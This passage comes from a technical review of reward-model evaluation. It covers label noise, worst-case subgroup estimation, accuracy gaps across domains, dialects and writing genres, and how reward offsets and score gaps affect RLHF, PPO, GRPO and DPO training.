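The usual way of validating a benchmark also favours common categories. Malik and colleagues checked whether reward models that scored higher on their benchmark also picked better answers on seven standard tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and general knowledge. Scores in the focus and ties domains correlated less strongly with those tests, which the researchers attribute to the tests not directly covering the same skills. A subset on Polish tax law would probably correlate weakly for the same reason, however well it tested that subject.

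### Scarce experts and unreliable labels

Besides writing more test items, someone has to judge which answer to each is better. Malik and colleagues checked every maths item by hand because even strong language models graded the answers unreliably. Judging answers to a Polish tax question takes an annotator who knows both the language and the law, and few people do.

Wrong labels lower measured accuracy without any fault in the reward model. If a share e of the labels is wrong, and the errors are unrelated to the reward model's mistakes, a model with true accuracy a has a measured accuracy of

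a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e.

Suppose a reward model is right 90% of the time in both a common category and a rare one. If 5% of the common category's test labels are wrong, the model's measured accuracy there is 86%. If non-specialists label the rare category and get 20% wrong, its measured accuracy there is 74%, a 12-point gap due entirely to label errors.

Label noise also makes differences in accuracy look smaller. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, true accuracies of 80% and 70% become measured accuracies of 65% and 60%. Detecting that five-point difference takes about 1,470 items in each category, instead of 290 for the original ten-point difference.

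Label errors can hide a reward model's failure if annotators make the same mistake. An annotator who doesn't write shell scripts might prefer a tidy but generic overview of scheduled tasks to a correct two-sentence answer about a lock file. A reward model that overrates generic answers would also score the overview higher, and the test would count its mistake as a success.

Labels from language models carry a similar risk. Zhou and colleagues had GPT-4 list five features that a good answer to each prompt should have, then rate 14 models' answers on a five-point scale. In a random sample of 200 pairs, its preferences matched people's on 75.4% of the helpfulness pairs and 78.0% of the harmlessness pairs. That sample is too small to check the labels in each of 49 scenarios. Bharadwaj's tests showed that language-model judges can share reward models' preference for vague answers, so their labels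 may not expose it.

Annotators can disagree without either being wrong. If 73% of people prefer an answer and the test records one person's choice, even a reward model that always ranks the majority's favourite first will score 73% on average. Lambert and colleagues put the accuracy ceiling on older preference test sets at 60 to 70% for this reason, and gave those sets half weight partly because of noise.

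Collecting several labels per item raises the score that a perfect reward model would get. If each annotator picks the better answer 73% of the time, the majority of three independent annotators will be right 82% of the time. But labelling more items may be a better use of the money. With 300 labels, researchers could estimate a reward model's true accuracy of 80% to within about 12 points by labelling 300 items once, or about 14 points by labelling 100 items three times. Both estimates require knowing how often annotators are wrong, which researchers would have to learn by labelling some items repeatedly or asking an expert to check them.

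Zhou and colleagues tried to reduce noise by giving more weight to pairs on which the votes of two large language models, ten from each, agreed. The weighting did not make the benchmark better at predicting which reward models would pick good answers outside it. It could also give rare categories less weight, because language models may be least consistent on the subjects their training data covers least.

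Another approach is to use test items whose answers can be checked without relying on opinion. Lambert and colleagues pair correct code with buggy code, and Malik and colleagues use short programs to check whether an answer follows an instruction, such as avoiding the letter u. This works for many technical categories, but it can't show whether a reward model's scores match what people want from a conversation in Polish.

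### Estimating the worst case without naming the groups

A table of results by category shows only the groups that researchers thought to list. A reward model might do well on tax law and on Polish but badly on tax law in Polish. *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations* (Li, Namkoong and Xia, 2024) estimates how badly a fixed model does on its worst group above a chosen size, without naming the group beforehand.

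Researchers choose a set of attributes, Z, such as a prompt's topic, language and length, and a minimum share of the data, α. Let μ(Z) be the expected loss for items with attributes Z. For a reward model, the loss on an item could be 1 if it ranks the answers wrongly and 0 otherwise, which makes μ(Z) an error rate. The worst-case loss is then the average of μ(Z) over the fraction α of the data where μ(Z) is highest. Li and colleagues compute it as

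W(α) = min over η of { η + (1/α) · average of max(μ(Z) − η, 0) }.

The best η is the threshold that separates the worst fraction α from the rest. In the table of invented results, if category is the only attribute and α = 5%, model B's worst group combines Bash (1% of items, 50% errors) with Polish conversation (4% of items, 30% errors), and its error rate is 34%. With α = 10%, the group also includes tax law and the error rate falls to 28%.

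Researchers who can't settle on a value of α can instead choose the highest loss they will accept and find the smallest α that meets that limit. If they accept 28% errors, the smallest α for model B is 10%. Every group that makes up at least a tenth of the data then has an error rate of 28% or less, but smaller groups may have higher rates.

In practice μ(Z) is unknown, because each test item shows only whether the reward model was right that time. Li and colleagues estimate the worst case in four steps:

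1. Divide the test items into several parts and set one aside.
2. Use the other parts to train a second model that predicts the loss from Z, and to find the threshold for the worst fraction α.
3. In the part set aside, average the highest predicted losses, then correct the result using the actual losses of the items above the threshold.
4. Repeat for each part and average the estimates.

If exactly a fraction α of the held-out items lies above the threshold, the corrected estimate equals the actual average loss of the items above it. Choosing the group with one set of items and measuring it with another also avoids mistaking a category whose loss is high by chance for a bad one.

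In an experiment with satellite images, the method identified the model that was most accurate on later images. Li and colleagues compared four image classifiers that were about 60% accurate on images from before 2014. One model had the lowest average loss, but another, CLIP WiSE-FT, had the lowest worst-case loss. On images from 2016 to 2018, CLIP WiSE-FT was 56% accurate and the others 51 to 53%. On images from Africa, where all four did worst, it was 38% accurate and the others 31 to 33%. In a second experiment, on doses of the blood thinner warfarin, four models had similar worst-case losses, but the loss on the worst 5% of patients was up to six times the average.

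Neither experiment involved a reward model, and preference data would fit several of the method's assumptions poorly. The test items must be independent draws from the population of interest and separate from the training data. Benchmark designers choose their items deliberately, so 5% of a benchmark may not represent 5% of real requests. Several pairs from one prompt are also not independent. The confidence intervals require μ(Z) to vary continuously around the threshold, which is impossible if Z takes only a few category labels as values.

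A small α brings back the shortage of test items. The worst 5% of RewardBench 2 would be about 93 items, and the worst 1% about 19. Li and colleagues' bounds on the estimation error grow in proportion to 1/α. If the second model has too few rare items to learn where the reward model fails, it will select a group that is not the worst, and the estimate will tend to overstate the reward model's performance.

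The results also depend on which attributes Z includes. If Z omits language, the method can't isolate failures in Polish. If Z is so detailed that it determines whether the reward model gets each item right, the worst group can consist entirely of errors. A reward model with an 18% error rate would then have a worst-case error rate of 100% at α = 5%. Li and colleagues acknowledge that considering every possible group can be too conservative.

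The method also assumes the labels are correct, so a category with many wrong labels can look like one that the reward model misjudges. It only regroups existing test items, so it can't find a failure on Bash questions if the benchmark has no Bash questions. When the items do exist, developers can use the predicted losses to choose which kinds of prompt to send to an expert next.

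## How accurately reward models judge different domains, languages and dialects

Reward models can be 30 percentage points more accurate on one kind of prompt than on another. Testing whether rarity causes this gap requires each category's accuracy and its share of the training comparisons, but few studies report both. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) estimated how common one dialect is in public preference data. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (Le, Cao and colleagues, 2026) trained reward models on one data set at a time, so each data set made up either all or none of a model's training data. In most other studies, low accuracy could just as well come from harder items, unreliable labels or a base model pretrained on little text about the subject.

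### Domains on RewardBench 2

The table gives the percentage accuracies that Malik and colleagues published for RewardBench 2 in 2025, with the number of items in each domain. Guessing would score 25%. The table leaves out the ties domain, whose score combines accuracy with the size of the gaps between scores. LMUnit and Gemini are language models acting as judges, and the other three are dedicated reward models.

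| Model | Factuality (475) | Precise instructions (160) | Maths (183) | Safety (450) | Focus (495) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 84.6 | 66.3 | 77.6 | 96.7 | 98.4 |
| LMUnit-Qwen2.5-72B | 87.2 | 54.4 | 72.7 | 91.3 | 96.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.5 | 61.9 | 89.8 | 88.1 | 80.5 |
| QRM-Gemma-2-27B | 78.5 | 37.2 | 70.0 | 95.8 | 95.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2 | 74.3 | 44.4 | 61.7 | 89.6 | 90.7 |

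All 21 leading models that Malik's team listed scored lowest on precise instructions, from 35% to 66%. The Skywork model had the highest overall score, 84.1%, but scored 32 points lower on precise instructions than on focus. That gap is too large to be due to chance, since the margin of error with 160 items is about 7 points.

Much of that gap comes from how the researchers made the wrong answers. For precise instructions, they added a constraint to each prompt, such as ending every sentence with an emoji, and paired one answer that met it with three that didn't. The wrong answers can be good in every other respect, so finding the fault means checking them sentence by sentence. For focus, they had a language model alter the prompt slightly and used answers to the altered version as the wrong answers. One item asks for the arguments for and against using the atomic bomb in 1945, and a wrong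 answer discusses the bombings' environmental effects.

A similar effect occurs within the domain of factuality. Reward models had more trouble with errors that language models made naturally than with errors that researchers had told the language models to insert. A domain's score therefore depends partly on which wrong answers the test's designers chose.

Which domains are hardest also depends on the model doing the judging. Gemini scored highest on maths, which was the Skywork model's second-worst domain. The Skywork model did best on focus, Gemini's third-best domain. Malik and colleagues didn't measure how common any of these domains was in the models' training data, so we can't tell from the scores whether the weak domains were also the rare ones.

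### Changing the preference data or the base model

Malik's team also trained its own reward models on two preference mixtures, each alone and both combined. The Tulu mixture has about 270,000 comparisons that GPT-4o labelled, and the Skywork mixture has about 80,000 that its makers selected from existing data sets. The table averages the published accuracies over five base models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

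| Training data | Factuality | Precise instructions | Maths | Safety | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu | 72.8 | 36.1 | 63.2 | 81.9 | 73.7 |
| Skywork | 61.9 | 37.1 | 63.0 | 88.7 | 89.0 |
| Both | 74.8 | 41.3 | 63.1 | 86.3 | 86.3 |

Preference data can change which domains a reward model judges well. Training on Skywork instead of Tulu raised accuracy by 15 points on focus and 7 on safety but lowered it by 11 on factuality. Each published figure is for the best of several training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little, but larger ones are informative because the test items and base models are the same in every row.

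The last row also gives some evidence about interference. Adding the Tulu comparisons cut the Skywork share from 100% to about 23% without changing the number of Skywork comparisons. Accuracy fell by less than 3 points on focus and a little over 2 on safety. If the Tulu data had simply outweighed the Skywork data, both scores should have fallen most of the way to their Tulu-only levels. The test is imperfect because the two mixtures differ in their labels and answers as well as their prompts, and the Tulu data may have taught some of the same preferences.

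Maths accuracy barely changed with the preference data but varied widely between base models. With the combined mixture, it ranged from 57.9% for a model built on Tulu 8B to 71.6% for one built on Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct. A reward model built on the much larger Llama 3.1 70B Instruct scored 69.9%. All three were trained on the same comparisons, so maths made up the same share of their training data. Malik and colleagues note that Qwen's instruction-tuned models are themselves strong at maths.

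### Everyday topics on which people disagree

RewardBench 2 mostly tests whether an answer is correct. Reward models are less accurate on tests of what an individual user liked. Jia, Song and colleagues (2025), in *User-centric Subjective Leaderboard by Customizable Reward Modeling*, collected 10,794 Arena votes on creative or everyday English prompts that didn't require technical accuracy. They sorted the prompts into 87 topics and set aside 980 comparisons from eight of them. They also set aside 793 comparisons from three groups of preference criteria, which are possible reasons for favouring one answer, such as its being concise.

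Seven existing reward models scored between 59.4% and 67.9% on the topic set and between 60.5% and 69.4% on the criterion set. Guessing would score 50%, and the margin of error is about 3 points. The Skywork model that led RewardBench 2 was again the most accurate, but its 68.7% average was much weaker than its 84.1% on RewardBench 2, where it had to pick the right answer from four. If it beat each of the three wrong answers there independently, 84.1% would correspond to about 94% on pairs.

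Jia's team held out the topics only from the models it trained. Nobody counted how often the topics occurred in the seven existing models' training data, so those models' scores don't measure accuracy on unfamiliar topics. The prompts are also a common kind of request. Creative writing and literature, the largest of 12 broad categories, supplied 18% of these votes, and generation was the largest category in InstructGPT's data.

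Disagreement between users is a more likely cause. Two annotators re-examined 50 of the comparisons and found both answers acceptable more than 92% of the time. Jia and colleagues had no repeated votes from which to estimate how often users agree, so the 73% used here is only an illustration. If 73% of users shared the majority's preference on a typical prompt, no reward model could score above 73%, and one that ranked the majority's favourite first for 91% of prompts would score 69%. The weakest of the seven, which scored about 60%, would be picking the majority's favourite for about 72% of prompts.

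Jia and colleagues then trained reward models that receive a written criterion along with the prompt and answers. Their best model picked the answer that matched the criterion 97.3% of the time, compared with 92.0% for GPT-4.1. The task was made easier by the way GPT-4o wrote each criterion, which was to read both answers and think of reasons to prefer one. Still, the result suggests that reward models err on these prompts because they lack information about the particular user's taste, which more comparisons from other users wouldn't supply.

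### Writing genres

Disagreement between users doesn't explain every low score on creative work. WritingPreferenceBench, which *Beyond Correctness* introduced, pairs answers to writing prompts after removing differences in objective quality. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), which reuses 263 of the pairs, eleven professional evaluators spent eight hours learning a common marking scheme, then scored each answer from 0 to 3 for creativity, style and emotional resonance. The two answers in a pair have similar lengths and no grammatical or factual errors. The pairs cover eight domains, including poetry, scriptwriting and promotional writing, and 51 narrower genres.

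*Beyond Correctness* (2025) reports that reward models that output only a score were right 52.7% of the time, barely better than guessing. Generative reward models, which write out their reasoning before judging, reached 81.8%. The labels can't be mostly noise if some models match them 82% of the time, so the near-chance result points to a failure of the score-only models. Models with 27 billion parameters did worse than models with 7 billion. The paper concludes that explicit reasoning is necessary for judging subjective quality, but the comparison can't establish this unless both kinds of model had the same training data.

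Individual models' accuracy ranged from 18.2% to 92% depending on the genre, with a standard deviation across genres of 10 to 14 points. Some of this variation could be sampling error. If true accuracy were 50%, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 10 points with 25 pairs per genre, but less than 4 with 200 pairs. If the lowest scores aren't due to chance, a model that scored 18% has learned nearly the opposite of the evaluators' preferences. *Beyond Correctness* attributes the spread to rules of thumb that work in some genres and fail in others. This is compatible with interference from common genres, but testing for interference would require counting the genres in each model's training data.

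### Moving a reward model to another data set

Le and colleagues trained separate reward models on the original labels of three helpfulness data sets, Anthropic Helpful, HelpSteer3 and UltraFeedback. They tested every model on all three sets, so two of each model's three tests used a data set absent from its training. Random guessing would score 50%. Each cell gives the accuracy of the reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B, then of the one built on Qwen3 8B, averaged over three training runs. The standard deviation between runs was below 0.8 percentage points.

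| Training data | HelpSteer3 (915 items) | Anthropic Helpful (2,332) | UltraFeedback (1,728) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3 / 79.2 | 61.0 / 58.4 | 73.5 / 71.9 |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8 / 65.4 | 72.6 / 71.3 | 71.5 / 75.2 |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3 / 69.7 | 64.7 / 63.0 | 77.3 / 77.4 |

Models trained on a different set were 8.4 points less accurate on average. Accuracy fell by 2 to 6 points on UltraFeedback and by 8 to 14 points on HelpSteer3.

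The data sets differ in more than topic. HelpSteer3's prompts average 565 tokens (words or word fragments) and its preferred answers 389, against 162 and 56 for Anthropic Helpful. HelpSteer3's labels combine graded judgments from several annotators, Anthropic's record a choice between two answers, and UltraFeedback's come from GPT-4. Le and colleagues say their results can't separate these causes. The 8.4-point drop is therefore the combined effect of unfamiliar prompts, unfamiliar answers and a different standard for which answer is better.

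They mainly studied training a large reward model on labels from a smaller one. Moving to a new data set lowered accuracy by an average of 5.2 points across the helpfulness sets and three more on harmlessness, even with the original labels. Replacing those labels with the smaller model's lowered accuracy on the new data set by only another 1.2 points.

Some of the reward models' accuracy on unseen data came from what they had learned in pretraining. Le's team added a penalty that keeps the reward model's internal activity on each answer close to that of the pretrained model. When a Llama model learned from the smaller model's HelpSteer3 labels, the penalty raised its accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2% and on UltraFeedback from 68.7% to 71.8%. Training without the penalty had evidently damaged features that were useful on other datasets. However, the same penalty lowered a Qwen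 model's accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 59.4% to 56.8%.

### Pairs on which reward models disagree

A fixed test set may miss the prompts that reward models judge worst. Luo, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Reward Model Generalization via Pairwise Maximum Discrepancy Competitions*, searched for them by comparing ten reward models with one another:

1. Draw 1,000 prompts from six benchmarks covering subjects such as maths, code and common sense, after having a language model rewrite them to be harder and more varied.
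2. Collect five answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 language models.
3. Rescale each reward model's scores so that its lowest is 0 and its highest is 1.
4. For each of the 45 possible pairings of reward models, select the ten comparisons on which the two differ most.
5. Have Claude Sonnet 4 choose the better answer in each of the 450 selected comparisons.

The reward models' agreement with Claude ranged from 24.9% to 91.6%. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B agreed with Claude least, though it had the best score on RewardBench 2. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, an older model that had scored 75.8% on that benchmark, agreed most.

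These percentages show how often each reward model agreed with Claude on the comparisons where it disagreed most sharply with another reward model. Claude can agree with only one of the two models each time, so the average over all ten is close to 50% however good they are. A score of 24.9% means that Claude usually sided with the other model. The low-scoring model could still be right about the great majority of comparisons, which the procedure never selects.

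The rescaling may also affect the ranking. If a reward model gives one answer an extremely high score, the rescaling squeezes its other scores together. The selected comparisons will then mostly be ones where its scores for the two answers are close and its opponent's are far apart, which puts it at a disadvantage. Each model's result is based on 90 comparisons and has a margin of error of up to 10 points. The results also depend on a single language-model judge, which may share some reward models' biases.

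Luo and colleagues give good reason to doubt that a high benchmark average carries over to unusual prompts. But their ranking pools all subjects and doesn't account for how common each was in training. A reward model could lose its disagreements because it learned little about rare subjects or because it misjudges answers on common ones.

### Dialects and languages

To isolate the effect of dialect on reward models, Mire and colleagues changed only the dialect of the test items. They rewrote the prompts and both answers of 1,843 RewardBench items that contained no code, putting them into African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and pronunciation. The rewriting followed 20 rules, ten for grammar and ten for spellings that reflect pronunciation. They compared each reward model's accuracy on the rewritten items with its accuracy on the originals, which are mostly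 in the mainstream English of white Americans.

All 17 reward models did worse on the rewritten items. Their accuracy on the original items ranged from 70% to 89%, where guessing would score 50%, and it fell by 1 to 7 points, with an average drop of 4. Twelve of the drops were statistically significant after correction for testing 17 models. When a prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN, one model whose overall accuracy fell by only a point scored a refusal above the answer "1234" in the original English but below it in the rewritten version.

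Because both versions contain the same questions and have the same labels, differences in subject or in annotators' opinions can't cause the gap. Mire's team suggests that the dialect's rarity in preference data partly explains it. To measure that rarity, they sampled up to 30,000 records from each public data set used to train the models and ran a classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language. The average score was between 0.05 and 0.08 for the 13 models whose data they could trace, compared with 0.39 for texts written by speakers of the dialect.

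The check supports the claim that such texts are rare, but it can't show whether a larger share would help, because all 13 models had so few of them. The published figures give a correlation of about −0.3 between a model's classifier score and the size of its drop. A negative correlation would be expected if exposure helped, but with 13 models and heavily rounded figures, it could easily be chance.

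The translation may account for part of the drop. In earlier work, students who speak the dialect rated the spelling rules' output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness. The rules turn "respect" into "respeck" and "remember" into "rememba", even in formal refusals, where hardly anyone would use those spellings. The classifier gave the rewritten answers an average score of 0.10, much closer to mainstream English than to real examples of the dialect. A reward model might therefore have misjudged answers because of odd spelling. Adding an equal number of meaningless misspellings to the original items would show how much of the 4-point drop the odd spelling explains.

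Mire and colleagues also scored 2,365 pairs of texts in which people had written both versions. The reward models didn't consistently favour mainstream English in these pairs, although they had in the machine-translated ones. The human-written texts came mostly from social media and had no prompts or labelled preferences, so they can't show whether the models are less accurate on natural writing.

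Translation causes similar problems in comparisons between languages. M-RewardBench (2024) keeps the subjects fixed by translating RewardBench's prompts. A reward model that scored lower in Polish than in English might have trained on too few Polish preference comparisons, but its base model might also have trained on little Polish text, or the translation might be poor. The underlying questions are also dated, since leading reward models scored at least 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the original. Researchers could isolate the effect of preference data by comparing languages that are about equally common in pretraining text but have different shares of the preference comparisons.

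### Rare categories judged well and common ones judged badly

The harmlessness sets that Le and colleagues tested include a clear case where a reward model did not do best on the kind of data it trained on, as would be expected if training share determined accuracy. The table has the same layout as the helpfulness table, with the Llama result first.

| Training data | Anthropic Harmless (2,298 items) | PKU-SafeRLHF (1,222) | RAIL (973) |
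|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Harmless | 72.5 / 72.7 | 92.6 / 93.2 | 90.2 / 87.5 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 64.9 / 64.5 | 89.3 / 88.1 | 81.2 / 81.5 |
| RAIL | 70.2 / 69.6 | 96.5 / 95.3 | 91.1 / 92.0 |

Models trained without PKU-SafeRLHF judged it more accurately than models trained on it alone. Models trained on RAIL, the smallest set, with 7,862 comparisons, had an advantage of about 7 points, well beyond the margin of error. A simple preference for short answers can't explain this, because the preferred answer is the longer one in 38% of PKU-SafeRLHF's pairs, so always choosing the shorter would score only about 62%. A likelier reason is that the pairs contrast a safer answer with a less safe one, a distinction that models can also learn from the other two sets. It is unclear why models learn this distinction less well from PKU-SafeRLHF's own training data, though noisier labels in that portion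 are one possibility.

By contrast, accuracy on Anthropic Harmless stayed below 73% even when that dataset supplied all the training data, and models trained only on RAIL came within about 3 points of that. More comparisons of the same kind would probably improve accuracy very little.

Size is an equally poor guide to accuracy across all six sets. In both the helpfulness and the harmlessness group, the larger the set, the less accurate its models were on its own test items. Anthropic Helpful has 115,396 training comparisons and an accuracy of about 72%, while HelpSteer3 has 17,708 and about 79%. The extra data presumably didn't cause the lower accuracy. The Anthropic sets may contain more pairs of responses that are close in quality, or less consistent labels, either of which would limit accuracy at any size.

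Mathematics is another fairly common category with low accuracy. Djuhera's team gives two figures for its share of TuluDPO, of which 16.7% is the likelier. Malik's team used a Tulu mixture of almost the same size, which is probably the same data. Reward models trained on that mixture averaged 63% on maths, 10 points below their score on factuality and 19 below safety.

Training data still matters. Le's experiments include 24 tests of a model on a data set it hadn't trained on. In 20 of them, a model trained on that set did better, and all four exceptions involved PKU-SafeRLHF. Training on comparisons from a category usually improves accuracy in that category, but differences in difficulty, labels and pretraining are large enough that the rarest category isn't necessarily the one a reward model judges least accurately.

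## What uneven rewards do when a language model is trained on them

A reward model can score answers in one category far lower than answers in another and still train the same policy as a reward model that scores both categories alike, because reinforcement learning changes how likely the policy is to give each possible answer to a prompt. If every answer to a Bash question scores five points lower than every answer to a general question, the policy still has to answer the Bash question, so it learns only from the differences in score between possible Bash answers.

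### Why an offset cancels out

For each prompt x, RLHF looks for the policy π that maximises

average of r(x, y) over answers y from π − β · KL(π, π_ref).

Here π_ref is the starting model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets how heavily the objective penalises that movement. The best policy is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

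where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Adding an amount b(x) to the score of every answer to x multiplies each numerator by exp(b(x)/β). It multiplies Z(x) by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. The offset doesn't change the Bradley–Terry loss either.

This holds even if the policy is too small to reach π*. The offset adds the same constant to the objective for every policy, so it can't change which one is best.

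The training loss doesn't correct an offset once it exists, as *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (2025) proves for every loss that depends only on the difference between two scores. Offsets can arise as a side effect of learning to rank. For example, the earlier reward model with a single weight adds 0.73 points for a bulleted list. If 80% of answers in one category contain lists and 10% do in another, the categories' average scores will differ by about half a point.

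### Score gaps set the strength of optimisation

For any two answers to a prompt, the formula for the best policy gives

π*(y₁)/π*(y₂) = [π_ref(y₁)/π_ref(y₂)] · exp((r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))/β).

Multiplying every score gap in a category by k therefore has the same effect as dividing β by k in that category. The table shows what happens when β is 0.5 and the starting model is equally likely to give a better or a worse answer.

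| Category and scoring | Better answer's score | Worse answer's score | Chance of the better answer after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 3.0 | 2.0 | 88% |
| Bash, offset only | −2.0 | −3.0 | 88% |
| Bash, small gap | −2.0 | −2.2 | 60% |
| Bash, large gap | −2.0 | −5.0 | 99.8% |
| Bash, wrong order | −2.4 | −2.0 | 31% |

The five-point offset has no effect. Shrinking the gap from 1 to 0.2 has the same effect as raising β from 0.5 to 2.5, so the policy barely improves on the starting model.

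In rare categories, regularisation or a short training run can leave the gaps between scores too small, while training to convergence on a few unanimous labels makes them far too large, as in the three-option example. If the scores are in the wrong order, stronger optimisation makes the policy worse. In the Bash example, lowering β to 0.1 would cut the chance of the better answer from 31% to about 2%.

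### One threshold for many prompts

Offsets matter when developers compare answers to different prompts. For example, some developers score a large pool of answers, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune a language model on them. A threshold that keeps half the answers in the first two rows of the table would keep both general answers, including the worse one, and discard both Bash answers.

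Real reward models give some prompts much higher average scores than others. On the HelpSteer2 data set, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski found that these differences between prompts accounted for 34 to 64% of the variance in six reward models' scores, but almost none of the variance in human ratings. A single score threshold for all prompts would therefore favour some prompts without support from the human ratings.

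The original HelpSteer ratings vary between prompts, which helps explain why subtracting each prompt's average score made selection worse. The subtraction replaced 23 to 50% of the selected answers. The new answers had average helpfulness ratings of 2.65 to 2.92, compared with 3.15 to 3.31 for those they replaced.

Ratings can also teach a reward model where to set each prompt's average score, which comparisons can't. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski trained small reward models on HelpSteer ratings with and without a loss term that matched each prompt's average score to its average rating. At 1.7 billion parameters, the term raised the average rating of answers selected across prompts by 0.12 points. The model trained without it ranked answers to the same prompt slightly more accurately (76.1%, against 75.3%), so pairwise accuracy doesn't show which model is better for selecting across prompts.

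A threshold chosen on one data set may also keep too much or too little of another. For five of the six reward models, a cutoff that kept 30% of answers in one half of HelpSteer kept 46 to 60% in HelpSteer2. None of these results shows harm to a trained policy. In a preliminary fine-tuning experiment, the researchers found no difference between data selected with and without the subtraction. They didn't report which categories gained or lost answers.

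### Offsets in PPO

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) uses a value function, which estimates the average reward the policy will get on a prompt. PPO subtracts this estimate from an answer's reward to get the answer's advantage. It then makes the answer more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative.

In the first two rows of the table, the correct values are 2.5 for the general question and −2.5 for the Bash question. With those values, the better answers have an advantage of +0.5 and the worse ones −0.5, so the offset disappears. If the value function starts at zero for both prompts, the worse general answer has an advantage of +2 and the better Bash answer has −2. An update based on one sampled answer can then move the policy in the wrong direction.

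These mistakes cancel on average. If a single parameter sets the log-odds of the better answer, the average gradient is 0.25 in both categories, whether or not the value function is correct. With correct values, every sampled answer gives a gradient of 0.25, but with values of zero, the gradient is +1.5 half the time and −1 the other half. An offset therefore mainly adds noise until the value function learns it, which may take longer for categories that are rare among the reinforcement-learning prompts. The cancellation may not be exact, because PPO limits how far each update can change an answer's probability.

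Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can update a policy differently for two reward models that differ only by an offset, if both runs start with the same value function. Their alternative samples two answers to each prompt and uses the difference between the answers' scores, which removes the offset. GPT-4 preferred its answers to PPO's 57% of the time. But the methods also differ in other ways, such as whether they update the policy on whole answers or individual tokens, and Wu and colleagues didn't vary the offset to measure its effect.

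An offset can weaken the training signal when developers normalise rewards across a batch. The four scores in the first two rows have a standard deviation of 2.55, so dividing by it shrinks each one-point gap to 0.39. Without the offset, the standard deviation would be 0.5 and each gap would grow to 2. If developers normalise before applying the KL penalty, the offset makes the reward about five times weaker relative to the penalty in both categories. Normalising advantages instead avoids this problem if the value function has already learned the offset.

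### Comparing answers to the same prompt

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) replaces the value function with a group of answers to the same prompt. The advantage of answer i is

A_i = (R_i − mean of the group's rewards) / standard deviation of the group's rewards.

*Before the Rollout Ends* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, shows that subtracting the mean exactly removes any offset shared by a whole group.

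Dividing by the standard deviation also removes differences in scale. In a group with one better and one worse answer, the advantages are +1 and −1 whether the score gap is 0.2 or 3. GRPO therefore strengthens the training signal in categories where the reward model barely separates the answers, even when the small differences are mostly noise.

GRPO can't correct a wrong ranking. For a related update rule, *Before the Rollout Ends* proves that if the scores rank the answers correctly, distorted gaps between the scores change only how much each pair of answers contributes to the update, not the direction of that contribution.

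### The gap between helpful and harmless data

Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reward Fairness in RLHF*, argue that differences in average reward between categories distort the policy. They trained a reward model on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless data. Its average scores for preferred and rejected answers were −1.39 and −2.26 on the helpful data, but −4.15 and −5.23 on the harmless data. They say that using such rewards for reinforcement learning or for selecting training answers makes a model more helpful but leads it to neglect harmlessness.

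The averages don't support that claim for ideal reinforcement learning. The offset of almost three points cancels because a refusal of a harmful request is compared only with other answers to that request. The average gap between preferred and rejected answers is 0.87 on helpful data and 1.08 on harmless data, so training would, if anything, optimise harmlessness slightly more strongly. The claim is more plausible when examples are selected with a single reward threshold, which would discard most of the harmless ones.

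The paper proposes two training losses that aim to make rewards more even. Both start from the score gap in each comparison, a_i = r(x_i, y_w) − r(x_i, y_l), and use a fairness measure F. In its usual form, F is the number of comparisons n times Jain's index,

J = (Σ a_i)² / (n Σ a_i²).

The index is 1 when all the gaps are equal. Gaps of 2 and 0.5 give about 0.74. The losses are:

- **Fairness regularisation:** −mean of log σ(a_i) − αF
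- **Fairness coefficient:** −mean of log σ(a_i) · F^γ

An offset leaves a_i unchanged, so neither loss responds to it directly. Both losses treat comparisons individually rather than by category, so they also even out gaps between strong and weak preferences within a category. As printed, the coefficient version favours uneven gaps, because the average log loss is positive and a smaller F therefore lowers the product. The code may use a different form.

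Ouyang, Hu and colleagues nevertheless report that both losses brought the score distributions for helpful and harmless data closer together. This would have to be a side effect of changes to parameters the two categories share. Accuracy barely changed. On the Helpful and Harmless test data, it was 73.8% with ordinary training, 73.6% with regularisation and 74.0% with the coefficient. On RewardBench, the figures were 78.1%, 78.4% and 77.5%.

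The policy experiments added the fairness terms to direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model, and used training data from two public datasets, UltraFeedback and SHP. The table gives length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2 and scores out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation.

| Starting model and measure | DPO | With regularisation | With coefficient |
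|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, AlpacaEval 2 | 16.7% | 20.5% | 21.1% |
| Llama 3, MT-Bench | 6.46 | 6.70 | 6.58 |
| Qwen 2.5, AlpacaEval 2 | 18.9% | 21.1% | 19.7% |
| Qwen 2.5, MT-Bench | 6.59 | 7.24 | 7.00 |

The policies improved on both benchmarks, but these measure general answer quality, not harmlessness. R-DPO, an existing method that penalises length, also achieved 20.9% with Llama 3 and 20.0% with Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval 2. The gains therefore don't show that an offset had caused a policy to neglect harmlessness. A direct test would add about three points to every score on harmless prompts, retrain the policy with the same reinforcement-learning method, and compare how often the original and retrained policies give harmful answers.

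### Average scores by academic field

Reward offsets also appear between academic fields. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested eight reward models on 2,000 papers from each of eight fields, including physics, economics and quantitative biology. Each prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the answer was the paper's own abstract.

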